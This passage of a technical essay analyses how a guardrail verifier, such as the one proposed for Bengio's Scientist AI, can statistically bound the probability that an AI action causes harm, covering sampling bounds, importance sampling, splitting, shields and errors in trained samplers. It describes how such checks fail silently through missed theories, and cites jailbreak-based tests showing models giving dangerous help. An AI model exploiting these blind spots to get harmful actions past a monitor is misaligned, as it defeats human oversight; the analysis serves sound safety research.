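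Engineers faced the same obstacle long before neural samplers. Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing could not establish the failure rates demanded of such software. Under the zero-hit formula, verifying a limit of one failure in a billion hours requires 4.6 billion hours without failure, or 525,000 years. Drawing a sample takes much less time than an hour of flight, so verifying a harm probability of one in a million is demanding but not hopeless.

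The proof relies on a theory τ* that the draws are unlikely to contain and that nothing else excludes. A verifier can therefore need fewer samples if it has a proof that no such theory exists, or if it searches for dangerous theories instead of drawing from the posterior.

### When each theory returns a probability

The verifier has already computed each theory's harm probability, so simulating a single outcome per theory discards information. The verifier could average the probabilities instead. Clopper–Pearson would then no longer apply, because it requires yes-or-no outcomes, but the Hoeffding and Chernoff bounds still would.

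The gain is largest when every sampled theory is reassuring. Let c be the highest harm probability among the N sampled theories. By the zero-hit argument, with confidence 1 − δ, the theories with a harm probability above c hold at most 1 − δ^(1/N) of the posterior. Even if all of them make harm certain, they add no more than that share to the average, so

μ ≤ c + 1 − δ^(1/N)

If every sampled theory puts the harm probability at or below half the threshold, 9.2 million draws establish that μ is within the limit. An action will always pass if all theories agree on a value in that range. With the yes-or-no test, it took 39 million draws to pass a comparable action 90% of the time.

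This formula fails if the harm probability under a single sampled theory reaches the threshold. In the waterworks example, theory B gives a harm probability of one in a million, so c equals the threshold. Suppose further data has eliminated theory C and left B with a posterior of 0.1. The average harm probability is then about 0.11 in a million, and the Chernoff bound, which uses the mean instead of the maximum, falls below the threshold after about 7 million draws.

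A proven upper bound on the harm probability would reduce the number of draws far more. If no theory can give the action a harm probability above b, the verifier can divide every value by b before applying the Chernoff bound, which cuts the number of draws by a factor of about 1/b. With b at one in a thousand, 4,600 draws that all return zero would be enough. A neural sampler does not provide such a proof, and theory C shows why the verifier can't assume such a bound.

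Samples can support an upper bound on an average only if the values have a known maximum. Budde and colleagues point out that without one, an outcome too rare to appear in the sample can dominate the average if it is large enough. A specification that limited the expected number of deaths would therefore need to set a maximum, while one that limits the probability of a yes-or-no harm already has a maximum of 1. For values in a known range, Budde and colleagues recommend the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the distribution of the sampled values can stray from the true distribution. In effect, it moves a fraction √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) of the sample up to the highest possible value and takes the mean. For rare harm, this method needs nearly as many samples as Hoeffding's inequality, because even with 4.6 million draws the fraction is about 0.00076, or 760 times the limit.

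### The failure of the normal approximation

Most textbooks use a different confidence interval from these three. It adds a multiple of the standard error, s/√N, to the sample mean, where s is the sample standard deviation. This relies on the central limit theorem, by which the mean of many independent draws is approximately normal.

If no draw is harmful, every value in the sample is 0, so s is 0 and the interval runs from 0 to 0, whether the sample has ten draws or ten million. The approximation needs a fair number of harmful draws to be accurate, but a sufficiently safe action will usually produce few or none. One harmful draw is still too few. If one draw in 4.6 million is harmful, the normal formula gives an upper bound of 0.72 in a million at δ = 0.01, and the verifier would allow the action, but the Clopper–Pearson bound is 1.44 in a million.

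Budde and colleagues found the same failure in statistical model checking, a branch of software verification that runs a probabilistic model many times to estimate how often it violates a property. In one of their examples, the expected value comes entirely from an outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The nominal 95% normal interval from 500 runs contained the true value only about 39% of the time, because the interval was wrong whenever the runs did not include the rare outcome, and 500 runs have only about a 39% chance of including it.

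Budde and colleagues require the stated confidence to hold for every possible value of the unknown probability, whereas several popular formulas achieve it only on average over those values. They call a procedure that meets this requirement "sound", but its output is a confidence bound, not a sound upper bound. In their survey of existing tools, the default method met the requirement in five of the eight tools that estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs, but in only two of the ten that set the number of runs during sampling.

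Many other tools recompute the interval after each run and stop when it is narrow enough. In its simplest form, with a normal interval, this scheme would stop almost immediately on a harm estimate, because the first few runs without harm already give an interval of zero width. Switching to a Clopper–Pearson interval is not enough, because the decision to stop still depends on the results. Budde and colleagues' tool computes the required number of runs beforehand.

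### Importance sampling

Importance sampling avoids the lower limit by no longer drawing from the posterior. The verifier draws theories from another distribution r, the proposal, which favours dangerous ones, and corrects for the bias with weights:

estimate = (1/N) · Σ [P(τᵢ)/r(τᵢ)] · P(H = 1 | action, τᵢ), for i = 1 to N

Suppose a theory with a posterior probability of two in a million makes harm certain, and no other theory predicts any harm. Sampling from the posterior produces this theory about once in 500,000 draws. If a proposal distribution instead picks it half the time, each appearance has a weight of four in a million, and a few dozen draws give an average close to the correct two in a million. The ideal proposal picks each theory in proportion to its posterior times its harm probability. Every weighted draw would then equal the overall harm probability μ exactly, but constructing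 this proposal requires knowing μ. The same weights can also be used separately to correct a sampler whose distribution q differs from the posterior.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a small transformer's top prediction would be a particular token, given inputs drawn from a distribution such as random strings of Python code. The transformers had one, two or four layers. To obtain reference values, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs, and selected 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ for each model and distribution. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 model calls, too few for plain sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

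Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling that use the model's gradients to find inputs likely to produce the target. The others, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, don't search for such inputs. The better of these methods splits the model's internal activations into two components and recombines them across samples as if they were independent, which turns n samples into n² synthetic ones. Importance sampling did best, and both approaches beat plain sampling. The scoring rule suited a safety application because it penalized an estimate ten times too low nearly five times as much as one ten times too high.

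None of these methods yields a confidence bound. Many of the raw estimates were zero, and Wu and Hilton had to adjust each method's output with a curve fitted to the reference values before they could score it. A verifier could not make this adjustment for a new action because it would have no reference values. Wu and Hilton also say that importance sampling is likely to fail when no search can find an example of the rare output. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Nobody can find an input that gives a particular hash, but its probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

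*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to larger models, estimating the probability that a safety-trained model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. The proposal distribution was an unsafe version of the same model, made by adding to its internal activations a vector that shifts it towards harmful answers. On 313 harmful requests and five models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, estimates from 1,000 weighted samples per request generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 plain ones. Across the paper's experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling.

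Angell and colleagues left out requests for which the 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful answer, so that comparison doesn't test estimates below about one in 10,000. Yet the method also produces much smaller estimates, including 5 in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4. That estimate may be right, but 10,000 samples without a harmful answer only show, with 95% confidence, that the probability is at most 3 in 10,000.

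A valid confidence bound from weighted samples requires a proven ceiling on the weighted values. If nobody can rule out a theory that has substantial posterior probability but that r almost never picks, the weights have no useful maximum, and the Hoeffding and Chernoff inequalities can't give a useful bound. With a proven ceiling, far fewer samples are needed. For example, if the weighted values were proven never to exceed 10 in a million, and the sampled values averaged 0.5 in a million, the Chernoff bound would fall below the threshold after fewer than 300 draws.

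One way to guarantee a ceiling on the weights is to draw half of the theories from the posterior and half from a proposal that favors dangerous theories. The combined distribution picks every theory at least half as often as the posterior does, so no weight exceeds 2. But if no harm appears in the sample, the verifier needs 9.2 million draws. Half of these come from the posterior, so it still needs the 4.6 million draws of plain sampling, plus the computation for the search. Angell and colleagues use a similar mixture but apply it to each token separately. This ensures that the proposal can produce every answer the original model can, but the ceiling grows with every token. With an equal mixture and a 100-token answer, it is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

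### Confident underestimates

The worst outcome of importance sampling is an estimate that is much too low but looks precise. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that this happens in a simple case. A quantity X follows the standard normal distribution, and harm occurs if X is very high or very low. The proposal distribution is the same bell curve shifted to the edge of the high region, so it almost never samples the low one.

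Suppose that harm occurs above 4.8 or below −3.84. The high region has a probability of 0.79 in a million and the low region 61.5 in a million, so the total is about 62 times the threshold of one in a million. About half the draws from a proposal centred on 4.8 land in the high region. After 10,000 draws, the estimate is close to 0.79 in a million, with a standard error of about 2%. The verifier adds a generous margin for error, but the result is still below the threshold, so it allows the action.

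The estimate is nevertheless unbiased. About one draw in 4 × 10¹⁷ would land in the low region, with a weight of at least 10¹³, and these draws would bring the average up to the correct value. In practice, no run contains one. The usual diagnostic, the spread of the weighted values, doesn't reveal the problem because the missing draws are the ones that would increase the spread. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this condition "under-coverage" and warns that the estimator can collapse even though the proposal finds the rare event more often.

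Arief and colleagues also observed the effect in an experiment with two random inputs and a harmful set that had two separate "most likely" points. A standard adaptive method settled on one of them, and its estimate was about 50% too low even though it reported a relative error below 5%. A proposal with two components gave accurate results. It is hard for a verifier to know how many components a proposal needs. In a space of theories, each separate mechanism by which an action could do harm may need its own component, and the waterworks has at least two such mechanisms, the coating and the lead.

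Their remedy is to overestimate the probability of harm on purpose. They assume that harm is monotone, meaning that if one combination of inputs is harmful, any combination at least as extreme in every input is harmful too. So if a simulation shows that a combination is safe, all less extreme combinations must also be safe. The method trains a neural network to separate safe from harmful inputs, then moves the boundary until everything not proved safe counts as harmful. It applies importance sampling to this enlarged set, using a sampling distribution with a component for each of the set's most likely points. The expected value of the estimate is then at least the true probability, however poor the network is. In a simulation of a self-driving car behind an erratic human driver, about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds were enough to assess whether the crash rate was below 10⁻⁸, whereas plain sampling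 would have taken 3.7 months.

Harder braking by the car in front plausibly makes a crash more likely, so monotonicity is a reasonable assumption for driving. Theories of the world have no comparable order. Adding a chemical reaction to a theory that predicts harm may produce a theory that predicts none, because the added reaction neutralizes the harmful one.

### Splitting

Splitting reaches rare outcomes in stages, without a proposal distribution. If harm requires six successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance, its probability is the product of those chances, or one in a million. A program can run many simulations up to the first step, copy those that got there, run the copies to the second step, and so on. A few thousand runs per stage can then replace millions of complete ones.

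This method suits a sampler that builds a theory one choice at a time. In the waterworks example, 100 plain draws would reach theory C about once. Suppose the verifier pauses all 100 after the first choice, when about 10 partial theories include a reaction and 90 do not. It copies and discards partial theories until there are 50 of each kind, then adjusts the weights so that the two groups keep their total probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. Each partial theory with a reaction now has a weight of 0.002. When the draws continue, a tenth of those 50 go on to include lead, which produces about five copies of theory C. Their total weight is 0.01, which is C's posterior probability.

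In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) apply this scheme to partly written answers. At fixed checkpoints, their algorithm uses the model's internal activations to group the answers by how likely they seem to end in harm, then gives each group about the same number of continuations. They prove that the estimate is unbiased however the algorithm forms the groups, though poor groups make it more variable.

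Unbiasedness protects a verifier no better here than in importance sampling. If the early choices give no hint of the danger, the algorithm has no basis for copying the right partial theories, and a hazard that depends on the last choice remains as rare as before. Arief and colleagues found that a standard splitting method gave estimates 30–40% too low in their two-input experiment. Liu and colleagues derive a normal distribution for the error, but it holds only in the limit of infinitely many samples. When no continuation reaches harm, the estimated error is again zero.

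### Shields and conversation certificates

Researchers already use sampled bounds to decide whether to permit an action, though with far looser limits than one in a million. A shield is a program that overrides an agent's action when it might lead to an unsafe state. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) builds a shield around a learned world model, which is a single network that predicts what happens next rather than a distribution over theories. Before each action, the shield simulates several possible futures in the model and counts how many stay safe for a set number of steps. If the estimated risk is too high, a backup policy trained to avoid violations takes over.

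The shield's guarantee comes from the two-sided Hoeffding inequality. To estimate the probability of staying safe to within ε, with failure chance δ, the shield needs ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) simulated futures if the model is exact. If the model is only approximately right, the shield needs four times as many. The relative entropy between the real and the predicted next state must also be at most ε²/(2n²) in every state, where n is the number of steps simulated. The shield allows an action only if the estimated risk is at least ε below the limit. For a limit of one in a million, with ε at half of that, it would need about 4 × 10¹³ simulated futures before every action. Over ten steps, the relative entropy could be at most about 10⁻¹⁵.

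The experiments, which had more modest aims, used three simulated navigation tasks in which a robot had to reach goals while avoiding hazards, seeing only camera images. On the simplest task, the best version of the shielded agent committed about 9,400 safety violations in a million frames of training, against 25,000 for a comparable agent that was only penalized for violations. The shielded agent also earned slightly less reward. The reduction in violations is large but still far short of the theorem's guarantee. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the condition on the model's accuracy is strong and may hold only after the agent has explored the environment thoroughly.

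Some loss of useful actions is unavoidable. Classical shields, which exclude unsafe states altogether, are guaranteed to be safe and to block no more actions than necessary. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) shows that a shield that accepts a small probability of harm cannot keep both of these strong guarantees.

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) apply a version of the test to language models in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, certifying the risk that a model gives dangerous help at some point in a conversation. They took 68 harmful goals involving chemical and biological weapons or cybercrime, and generated 100 related but less harmful questions for each. Random walks among similar questions produced conversations that approached the goal indirectly. In one variant, the next question depended on whether the model had refused the last one.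 For each goal and type of conversation, they sampled 50 conversations, had another language model judge the answers, and computed a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval.

The lower ends of these intervals are more informative than the upper ends. With some jailbreak prompts mixed in, the median interval for DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime ran from 72% to 94%, so 50 conversations were enough to show that the model was unsafe under that test. The lowest median upper bound for any model was 7.1%, for Amazon's Nova Premier. The zero-hit formula gives the same value for 50 clean draws when half of δ goes to each end of the interval: 1 − 0.025^(1/50) = 0.071. Even a model that never gave a dangerous answer would therefore receive an upper bound of 7.1%. To bring that bound down to one in a million at the same confidence, Wang and colleagues would need 3.7 million clean conversations for each goal and type of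 conversation.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) applied Clopper–Pearson to repeated answers to a single prompt. When randomness was set low, none of the sampled answers was harmful, so the lower bound on the probability of harm stayed at zero. They then computed a lower bound by searching the tree of possible answers instead. A lower bound can prove that a model is dangerous but cannot justify allowing an action.

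## Amortization error: when the sampler is not the posterior

The sample sizes worked out so far assume a perfect sampler. A trained network draws theories from its own distribution q, so its draws carry information about q alone. The Hoeffding, Chernoff and Clopper–Pearson procedures all bound the average harm under q:

μ_q = Σ q(τ) · P(H = 1 | action, τ)

The verifier needs a bound on μ, which is the sum that defines μ_q with the posterior P(τ | D) in place of q(τ). More draws from q reduce the uncertainty about μ_q but do not change the gap between μ_q and μ.

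### From harm under q to harm under P

The total variation distance between P and q, written TV(P, q), measures how much probability q puts in the wrong place. It adds up P − q over all the theories to which P gives more probability than q does. To see how it limits the gap, write h(τ) for the harm probability under theory τ. Then

μ − μ_q = Σ [P(τ | D) − q(τ)] · h(τ)

Theories to which q gives too much probability contribute zero or less to this sum, so leaving them out can only raise it. For the remaining theories h(τ) is at most 1, so what is left is at most TV(P, q). Therefore

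μ ≤ μ_q + TV(P, q)

The two sides are equal if harm is certain under every theory that q underweights and impossible under all the others. So without further information about the theories, a verifier has to add the whole distance to its bound. To meet the limit of one in a million, it might use 9.2 million harmless draws to show that μ_q is at most 0.5 in a million, and a separate proof to show the same bound for TV(P, q). The draws only take time, but the proof is hard because it has to cover theories that the network may never produce.

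Training usually reduces a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from P, which is the average of ln(q/P) over draws from q. Its unit is the nat. Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

TV(P, q) ≤ √(KL(q‖P) / 2)

This bound guarantees a gap of at most one in a million only if the divergence is at most 2 × 10⁻¹² nats. Single-precision arithmetic rounds numbers near 1 in steps of about 10⁻⁷, so the required divergence is far smaller than the rounding error in an ordinary network's outputs.

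Pinsker's inequality has to cover every pattern of harm, including actions that are harmful under half the posterior. When harm is rare, a weaker condition is enough. Recording only whether harm occurred discards information about which theory was drawn, and discarding information cannot increase a divergence. The relative entropy kl from the Chernoff bound therefore satisfies

kl(μ_q, μ) ≤ KL(q‖P)

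If μ_q is zero, this gives μ ≤ 1 − exp(−KL(q‖P)), which is approximately KL(q‖P) when the divergence is small. A divergence of at most 10⁻⁶ nats is then enough to keep μ within a threshold of 10⁻⁶, whereas Pinsker's inequality would require a divergence 500,000 times smaller. If μ_q is half the threshold, the divergence must be at most about 0.15 × 10⁻⁶ nats.

### When a thousandth of the posterior is missing

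Suppose a group of theories has 0.001 of the posterior mass, and the action is certain to cause harm under all of them and harmless under every other theory. The sampler never draws from the harmful group but draws the other theories in exactly the right proportions. The missed mass m and the average harm μ are then both 0.001, so μ is 1,000 times the limit.

Every draw is harmless, however many the verifier takes. The Clopper–Pearson bound at δ = 0.01 then depends only on the number of draws.

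| Draws, all harmless | Upper bound on harm | Average harm under the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,600 in a million | 1,000 in a million |
| 4.6 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 in a million |
| 1 billion | 0.0046 in a million | 1,000 in a million |

With 1,000 draws, the bound happens to lie above the average harm under the posterior. After about 4,600 draws it falls below that average, and each further draw increases the error. The theorem behind the bound still holds, because it bounds average harm under q, which is zero. A perfect sampler would have had a 99% chance of drawing a harmful theory within those 4,600 draws.

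KL(q‖P) can be small even when the network misses theories that have positive probability under P. Here, the network's probability is too high by the same factor, 1/0.999, on every theory it draws, so KL(q‖P) is −ln(0.999), or about 0.001 nats. KL(P‖q) is infinite because q gives the missing theories zero probability. Training on KL(P‖q) would expose the gap, but it requires draws from P, and the network is used because those draws aren't available.

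### A training loss near zero

A flow network is trained on a different quantity again, the mismatch between its flows and the scores of the theories it builds. One common version is the trajectory balance loss, which Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, analyse along with two others. The network learns an estimate Ẑ of the total score of all theories. If there is only one way to build each theory, the loss on a theory is

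loss(τ) = ½ · [ln(Ẑ · q(τ) / score(τ))]²

The score is the prior times the likelihood. If the loss is zero on every theory, q equals the posterior.

Now let the posterior have two modes, or concentrations of probability. For simplicity each is a single theory, one harmless and one harmful.

| | Harmless mode | Harmful mode |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 999 | 1 |
| Posterior probability | 0.999 | 0.001 |
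| Network's probability | 1 − 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² |
| Loss when Ẑ = 999 | practically 0 | 215 |

The loss on the harmful mode is huge, but the network draws that mode only once in a trillion attempts. The average loss over the network's own draws is therefore about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so training on those draws has almost no loss left to reduce. The same problem can exist at the start of training, because an untrained network that makes 40 yes-or-no choices at random reaches any one combination about once in a trillion attempts.

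The gap does not show up in the loss because the total Ẑ is learned. If Ẑ were fixed at its correct value of 1,000, the harmless mode would have a loss of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and no adjustment could remove that loss without including the harmful mode. But the correct total is the denominator of Bayes' rule, which the method is designed to avoid computing.

Hu and colleagues prove how far a small loss can be trusted. Their theorem bounds the sum of the two divergences:

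KL(q‖P) + KL(P‖q) ≤ c · √(2 · R · L)

L is the average training loss, and c is the sum of the absolute differences between the network's probabilities and the correct ones, which is at most 2 for trajectory balance. R is a coverage ratio that compares where the network is wrong with where training samples. It is large if training rarely visits the theories on which the network errs. In the two-mode case, c is 0.002 and R is 5 × 10¹¹. The theorem gives a bound of 0.029 nats, while the actual sum is 0.021. The bound is fairly tight here, but only someone who already knew about the harmful mode could have calculated R. If training never visits a theory on which the network errs, R is infinite and the bound is vacuous.

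Even with perfect coverage (R = 1), this theorem and Pinsker's inequality guarantee a total variation distance of at most one in a million only if the loss is at most 2 × 10⁻¹². Under further assumptions, Hu and colleagues show that the expected loss falls in proportion to 1/T after T training steps, down to a floor that depends on what the network's architecture can represent. They note that these assumptions still need checking in practice, particularly for neural networks. If the constant of proportionality were 1 and the floor zero, reaching a loss of 2 × 10⁻¹² would take 500 billion steps.

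### Missing modes, spurious modes and inaccurate probabilities

In the 2024 post on a cautious Scientist AI, Bengio sorts a sampler's errors into three categories. A missing mode is a theory that has high posterior probability but gets almost none from the network. A spurious mode is a wrong theory that the network treats as plausible. Inaccurate probabilities are small numerical errors on theories that the network includes.

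Bengio considers missing modes the serious danger, since they can make the network confidently wrong about harm. Spurious modes mostly make the guardrail too cautious, because it may block an action based on an implausible theory, but the correct theory is still included. Spurious modes are also easier to find, because the network draws them often and anyone can check a drawn theory against the data, whereas missing modes are never drawn. Bengio suggests using the training error to measure inaccuracies in the probabilities and widening the confidence interval to match.

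This ranking suits a guardrail that blocks an action whenever any plausible theory predicts serious harm, but it is less reassuring for average harm. Probabilities must add up to 1, so a spurious theory takes probability from the others. If average harm is 1.6 in a million and half of q goes to spurious theories that predict no harm, the sampler's average drops to 0.8 in a million and the verifier allows the action. Inaccurate probabilities can have the same effect. If one theory makes harm certain and has a posterior probability of two in a million, a network that draws it with a probability of 0.5 in a million is off by only 1.5 in a million, yet the verifier reaches the wrong verdict. Such a theory is too improbable to count as a mode, so a check designed to find high-probability theories would miss it.

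Bengio proposes using human knowledge to address missing modes. If people can translate the network's theories into ordinary language and back, developers can give it every theory in the scientific literature and check that none of the plausible ones is missing. The network could then miss only theories that people have missed too. Theories from the literature would also start with a favourable prior, because a citation can be much shorter than a full description.

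The check is feasible because it doesn't require the total score. In the two-mode case, presenting the harmful theory to the network once would reveal the loss of 215. For the waterworks, a chemist's paper on lead pipes might be enough to recover theory C. But the guarantee covers only theories that someone has written down in enough detail to calculate how well they fit the data. A new action by an advanced AI system is a likely source of hazards that no paper describes.

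### Errors in trained flow networks

It is hard to measure how far real flow networks are from their targets, because the target is known exactly only in small problems. The most direct study, *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (da Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025), combines theorems with tests on standard benchmarks such as generating sets, sequences and evolutionary trees.

One of their theorems shows how an error in a single flow spreads. In the waterworks network, where the total flow is 20, adding 0.00002 to the flow into the branch where the disinfectant reacts with something gives a total variation distance between 0.90 and 0.99 in a million. An error of one millionth of the total flow is therefore enough to reach nearly the whole limit. Errors near the starting point can have a larger effect than errors near the finished theories, because more theories lie downstream.

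Some errors come from the architecture, and training can't remove them. Many samplers that build graphs use graph neural networks, which can't distinguish certain graphs. If the network represents two choices identically, it must give them equal probability. Da Silva and colleagues built cases with two possible results, whose correct probabilities were 0.1 and 0.9. The standard network gave each 0.5, an error of 0.4 that stayed constant throughout training. A modified network that also uses the graph each choice would produce learned the right probabilities. The same problem could arise when the theories are causal diagrams, and one of the diagrams the network can't distinguish might be the one that predicts harm.

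The usual ways of evaluating these networks did not detect wrong distributions. One popular "accuracy" measure compares the average score of the drawn objects with the average a correct sampler would achieve, and caps the result at 100%. Da Silva and colleagues tested two variants of the flow network that provably sample from the wrong distribution, and both received 100% on every task. The standard network, which learned roughly the right distribution, received between 81% and 97%. Concentrating on high-scoring objects raises a sampler's result, so the measure can favour networks that undersample the rest of the posterior.

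Those two variants also show that a loss can be misleading even when it is zero everywhere. Their loss did not force the flow into a finished object to equal its score. A network trained this way can satisfy every training equation and still sample objects in proportion to the score times an arbitrary factor. Da Silva and colleagues have reason to believe that some of the original experiments with these variants omitted this constraint. If so, the published evaluations did not reveal the mistake.

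### What the Scientist AI paper assumes about accuracy

*Safety from Honesty*, the 2026 paper on Scientist AI by Bengio and colleagues, assumes rather than proves that the Predictor approaches the posterior on the queries it will receive after deployment. Under this assumption, as training continues, the share of those queries on which its answer differs from the posterior by more than some margin goes to zero, and so does the margin.

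They use this to prove a property called epistemic caution. For a small tolerance ρ, a failure is a query to which the Predictor assigns a probability below ρ/2 when the posterior probability is above ρ, or above 1 − ρ/2 when the posterior probability is below 1 − ρ. Every failure involves an error of more than ρ/2. Once the margin is below ρ/2, failures can occur only on queries whose error falls outside the margin, and the share of such queries shrinks toward zero. If ρ is one in a million, one kind of failure is an action that the Predictor rates below 0.5 in a million when its posterior probability of harm is above one in a million.

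The proof is sound, but it only limits how common failures are and does not identify the queries where they occur. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, there may be rare queries on which the Predictor is overconfident. They compare these to experiments in a new regime that overturn an established scientific theory. A low failure rate does not rule out failures on dangerous actions if those actions are also rare. If one query in 10,000 concerns a potentially catastrophic action, the Predictor could be wrong on every such query and still be within the margin on 99.99% of queries.

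When a decision depends on whether harm is below a threshold θ, Bengio and colleagues recommend a conservative margin. If the Predictor's error is at most ε on all but a share β of queries, then a predicted harm below θ − ε shows that average harm is below θ, except on that share. In the running example, ε has to be less than one in a million, or the verifier would have to block everything. The share β acts like the failure chance δ of a confidence bound, so it too should be no more than one in a million. Bengio and colleagues give no value for ε or β. They leave quantifying the error to future work and suggest building an explicit estimator of it. An earlier paper by Bengio and colleagues, on a Bayesian oracle, listed the conservative correction of a learned predictor's errors as an open problem.

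Another difficulty is that the accuracy assumption concerns absolute differences between probabilities, while the paper's guardrail compares log-odds. Suppose the posterior probability of harm is one in a million if the system withholds an answer and four in a million if it releases it. Releasing the answer then raises the log-odds of harm by 1.39. A Predictor that is within one in a million of both values could report two and three in a million, a rise of only 0.41. At such low probabilities, the accuracy assumption can control the guardrail's decisions only if the error is small compared with the probabilities.

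The paper's main theorem, on dangerous Predictors, does not close this gap, because it concerns coordinated errors and excludes honest mistakes. Bengio and colleagues illustrate such coordination with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 critical turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, one Predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000. But a verifier that judges a single action can fail through a single error, which 1% of Predictors would make in this example.

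Errors are also much more likely to occur together when they share a cause than when they are independent. If a Predictor gives no weight to the theory that a certain style of conversation worsens depression, it may misjudge all 10,000 turns for that one reason. The theorem still applies because it does not assume independence, but the fraction of dangerous Predictors could be far larger than the illustration suggests.

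### Exploration during training

A network that never visits some theories can be trained off-policy, on theories drawn by a different, more exploratory process. Bengio recommends this for missing modes, pointing out that the exploration is among hypotheses and involves no risky actions in the world.

A simple exploration scheme picks a branch at random with probability 0.1 at each fork and otherwise follows the network. In the two-mode case, where a single fork separates the modes, 5% of training draws would reach the harmful theory. Its loss of 215 would dominate the average, and training would soon correct the error. The scheme works when the harmful theory is one or two unlikely choices away, but if reaching it takes ten in a row, the scheme finds it only about once in 10¹³ draws.

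A flow network trained with this kind of exploration may also draw too often from a region it has already learned well and misrepresent other regions of high probability. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) shows such a network trained on a target made of several rings. *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks* (Atanackovic and Emmanuel Bengio, 2024) found that these networks are sensitive to off-policy training, contrary to the common view.

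Exploration therefore improves q without certifying it. To turn a low loss into a bound, the verifier needs a limit on the coverage ratio R. Establishing that limit requires knowing that the exploratory process reaches every region where q might be wrong, which is a fact about P that exploration doesn't provide.

### Calibration and consistency checks

A calibration check tests the sampler on simulated problems with known answers. It draws a theory from the prior and uses it to simulate a dataset. The theory is an exact draw from the posterior given that dataset, and this one draw is enough to test whether the sampler gives it a reasonable probability. Over many repetitions, the fraction of cases in which the sampler gives the original theory almost no probability is an estimate of the average posterior mass the sampler misses.

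This check is the only remedy here that requires no knowledge of the real posterior, but, as before, it needs many samples. To show with 99% confidence that the average missed mass is at most one in a million, it needs 4.6 million simulated datasets without a miss. A network that accepts any dataset can process them quickly, but a network trained for one particular dataset would have to be retrained for each of them.

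The result is also an average over datasets, and the verifier has only one real dataset. If the average missed mass is one in 100 million, then at most 1% of datasets can have a missed mass above one in a million. Establishing that average takes 460 million simulations. The 1% is a share of datasets simulated from the prior. The real data for a system like Scientist AI would be a large part of recorded human knowledge, which nobody can simulate millions of times.

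A sampler can pass a calibration check without being informative. One that ignored the data and drew from the prior would pass, because the prior is correct on average over simulated datasets.

Da Silva and colleagues propose a check that works on the real dataset. It compares the relative probabilities of a small group of theories under q with their relative scores, so the unknown total cancels out. In their tests, the average mismatch over many groups closely tracked the true total variation distance, with rank correlations of 0.99 for sets and 0.90 for sequences, and took up to 1,000 times less computation.

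As a diagnostic this is a clear improvement on the popular measures. As a source of bounds it has the familiar gap. If the sets contain only theories that the network draws, the two-mode network passes perfectly. The theory behind the check requires that every possible set have some chance of selection, and da Silva and colleagues prove a confidence bound under that condition:

TV(P, q) ≤ average mismatch + (number of theories / 2b) · (largest error on any set) + √(2 ln(1/δ) / k)

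Here b is the number of theories in a set and k is the number of sets checked. To reduce the last term to one in a million at δ = 0.01, the verifier must check 9.2 × 10¹² sets. The middle term is worse because its multiplier is about 2 × 10¹⁶ for causal diagrams with ten variables and sets of 100 theories, and because the largest error on any set depends on the posterior probabilities that the verifier is trying to learn about.

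### Importance weights as a correction

Importance weights, used earlier to oversample dangerous theories, can also correct the sampler. The verifier weights each drawn theory by its score divided by q(τ), then divides each weight by the sum of all the weights, which removes the unknown total. If the network draws a theory at a quarter of the correct rate, that theory counts four times as much when drawn. This corrects inaccurate probabilities and reduces the influence of spurious modes.

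Reweighting draws cannot correct for a theory that the sampler never produces. In the two-mode case, every sample of practical size contains only the harmless theory, so each draw has the same weight and the corrected harm estimate is still zero.

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that, in a fairly general setting, the correction needs about exp(D) samples for an accurate estimate, where D is the divergence of the sampling distribution from the target. The estimate fails with far fewer samples and succeeds with far more.

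The right target for the formula depends on the quantity being estimated. For quantities that depend on the bulk of the posterior, the target is the whole posterior and D is KL(P‖q). In the two-mode case this is only 0.02 nats, so about one sample is enough. Average harm, however, depends entirely on the harmful theory, so its target is the posterior restricted to harm. D is then 27.6 nats, and it takes exp(27.6), or about 10¹², draws to see the harmful theory once.

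A related measure, ρ, is more sensitive to neglected theories. It is 1 plus the chi-square divergence between target and proposal, which equals the average squared weight when the weights average 1. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) gives necessary and sufficient sample sizes in terms of ρ. In the two-mode case, ρ is about a million, even though the network handles 99.9% of the posterior correctly. As a rule of thumb, N weighted draws are as accurate as N/ρ exact ones, so 4.6 million weighted draws are about as accurate as five exact ones.

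Practitioners often estimate this "effective sample size" from the weights. Here all the observed weights are equal, so the estimate would be the full 4.6 million. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) shows that whenever the sample is smaller than necessary, importance sampling has a high probability of significant error for some quantities. One such quantity is the harm probability of an action that is dangerous only under neglected theories.

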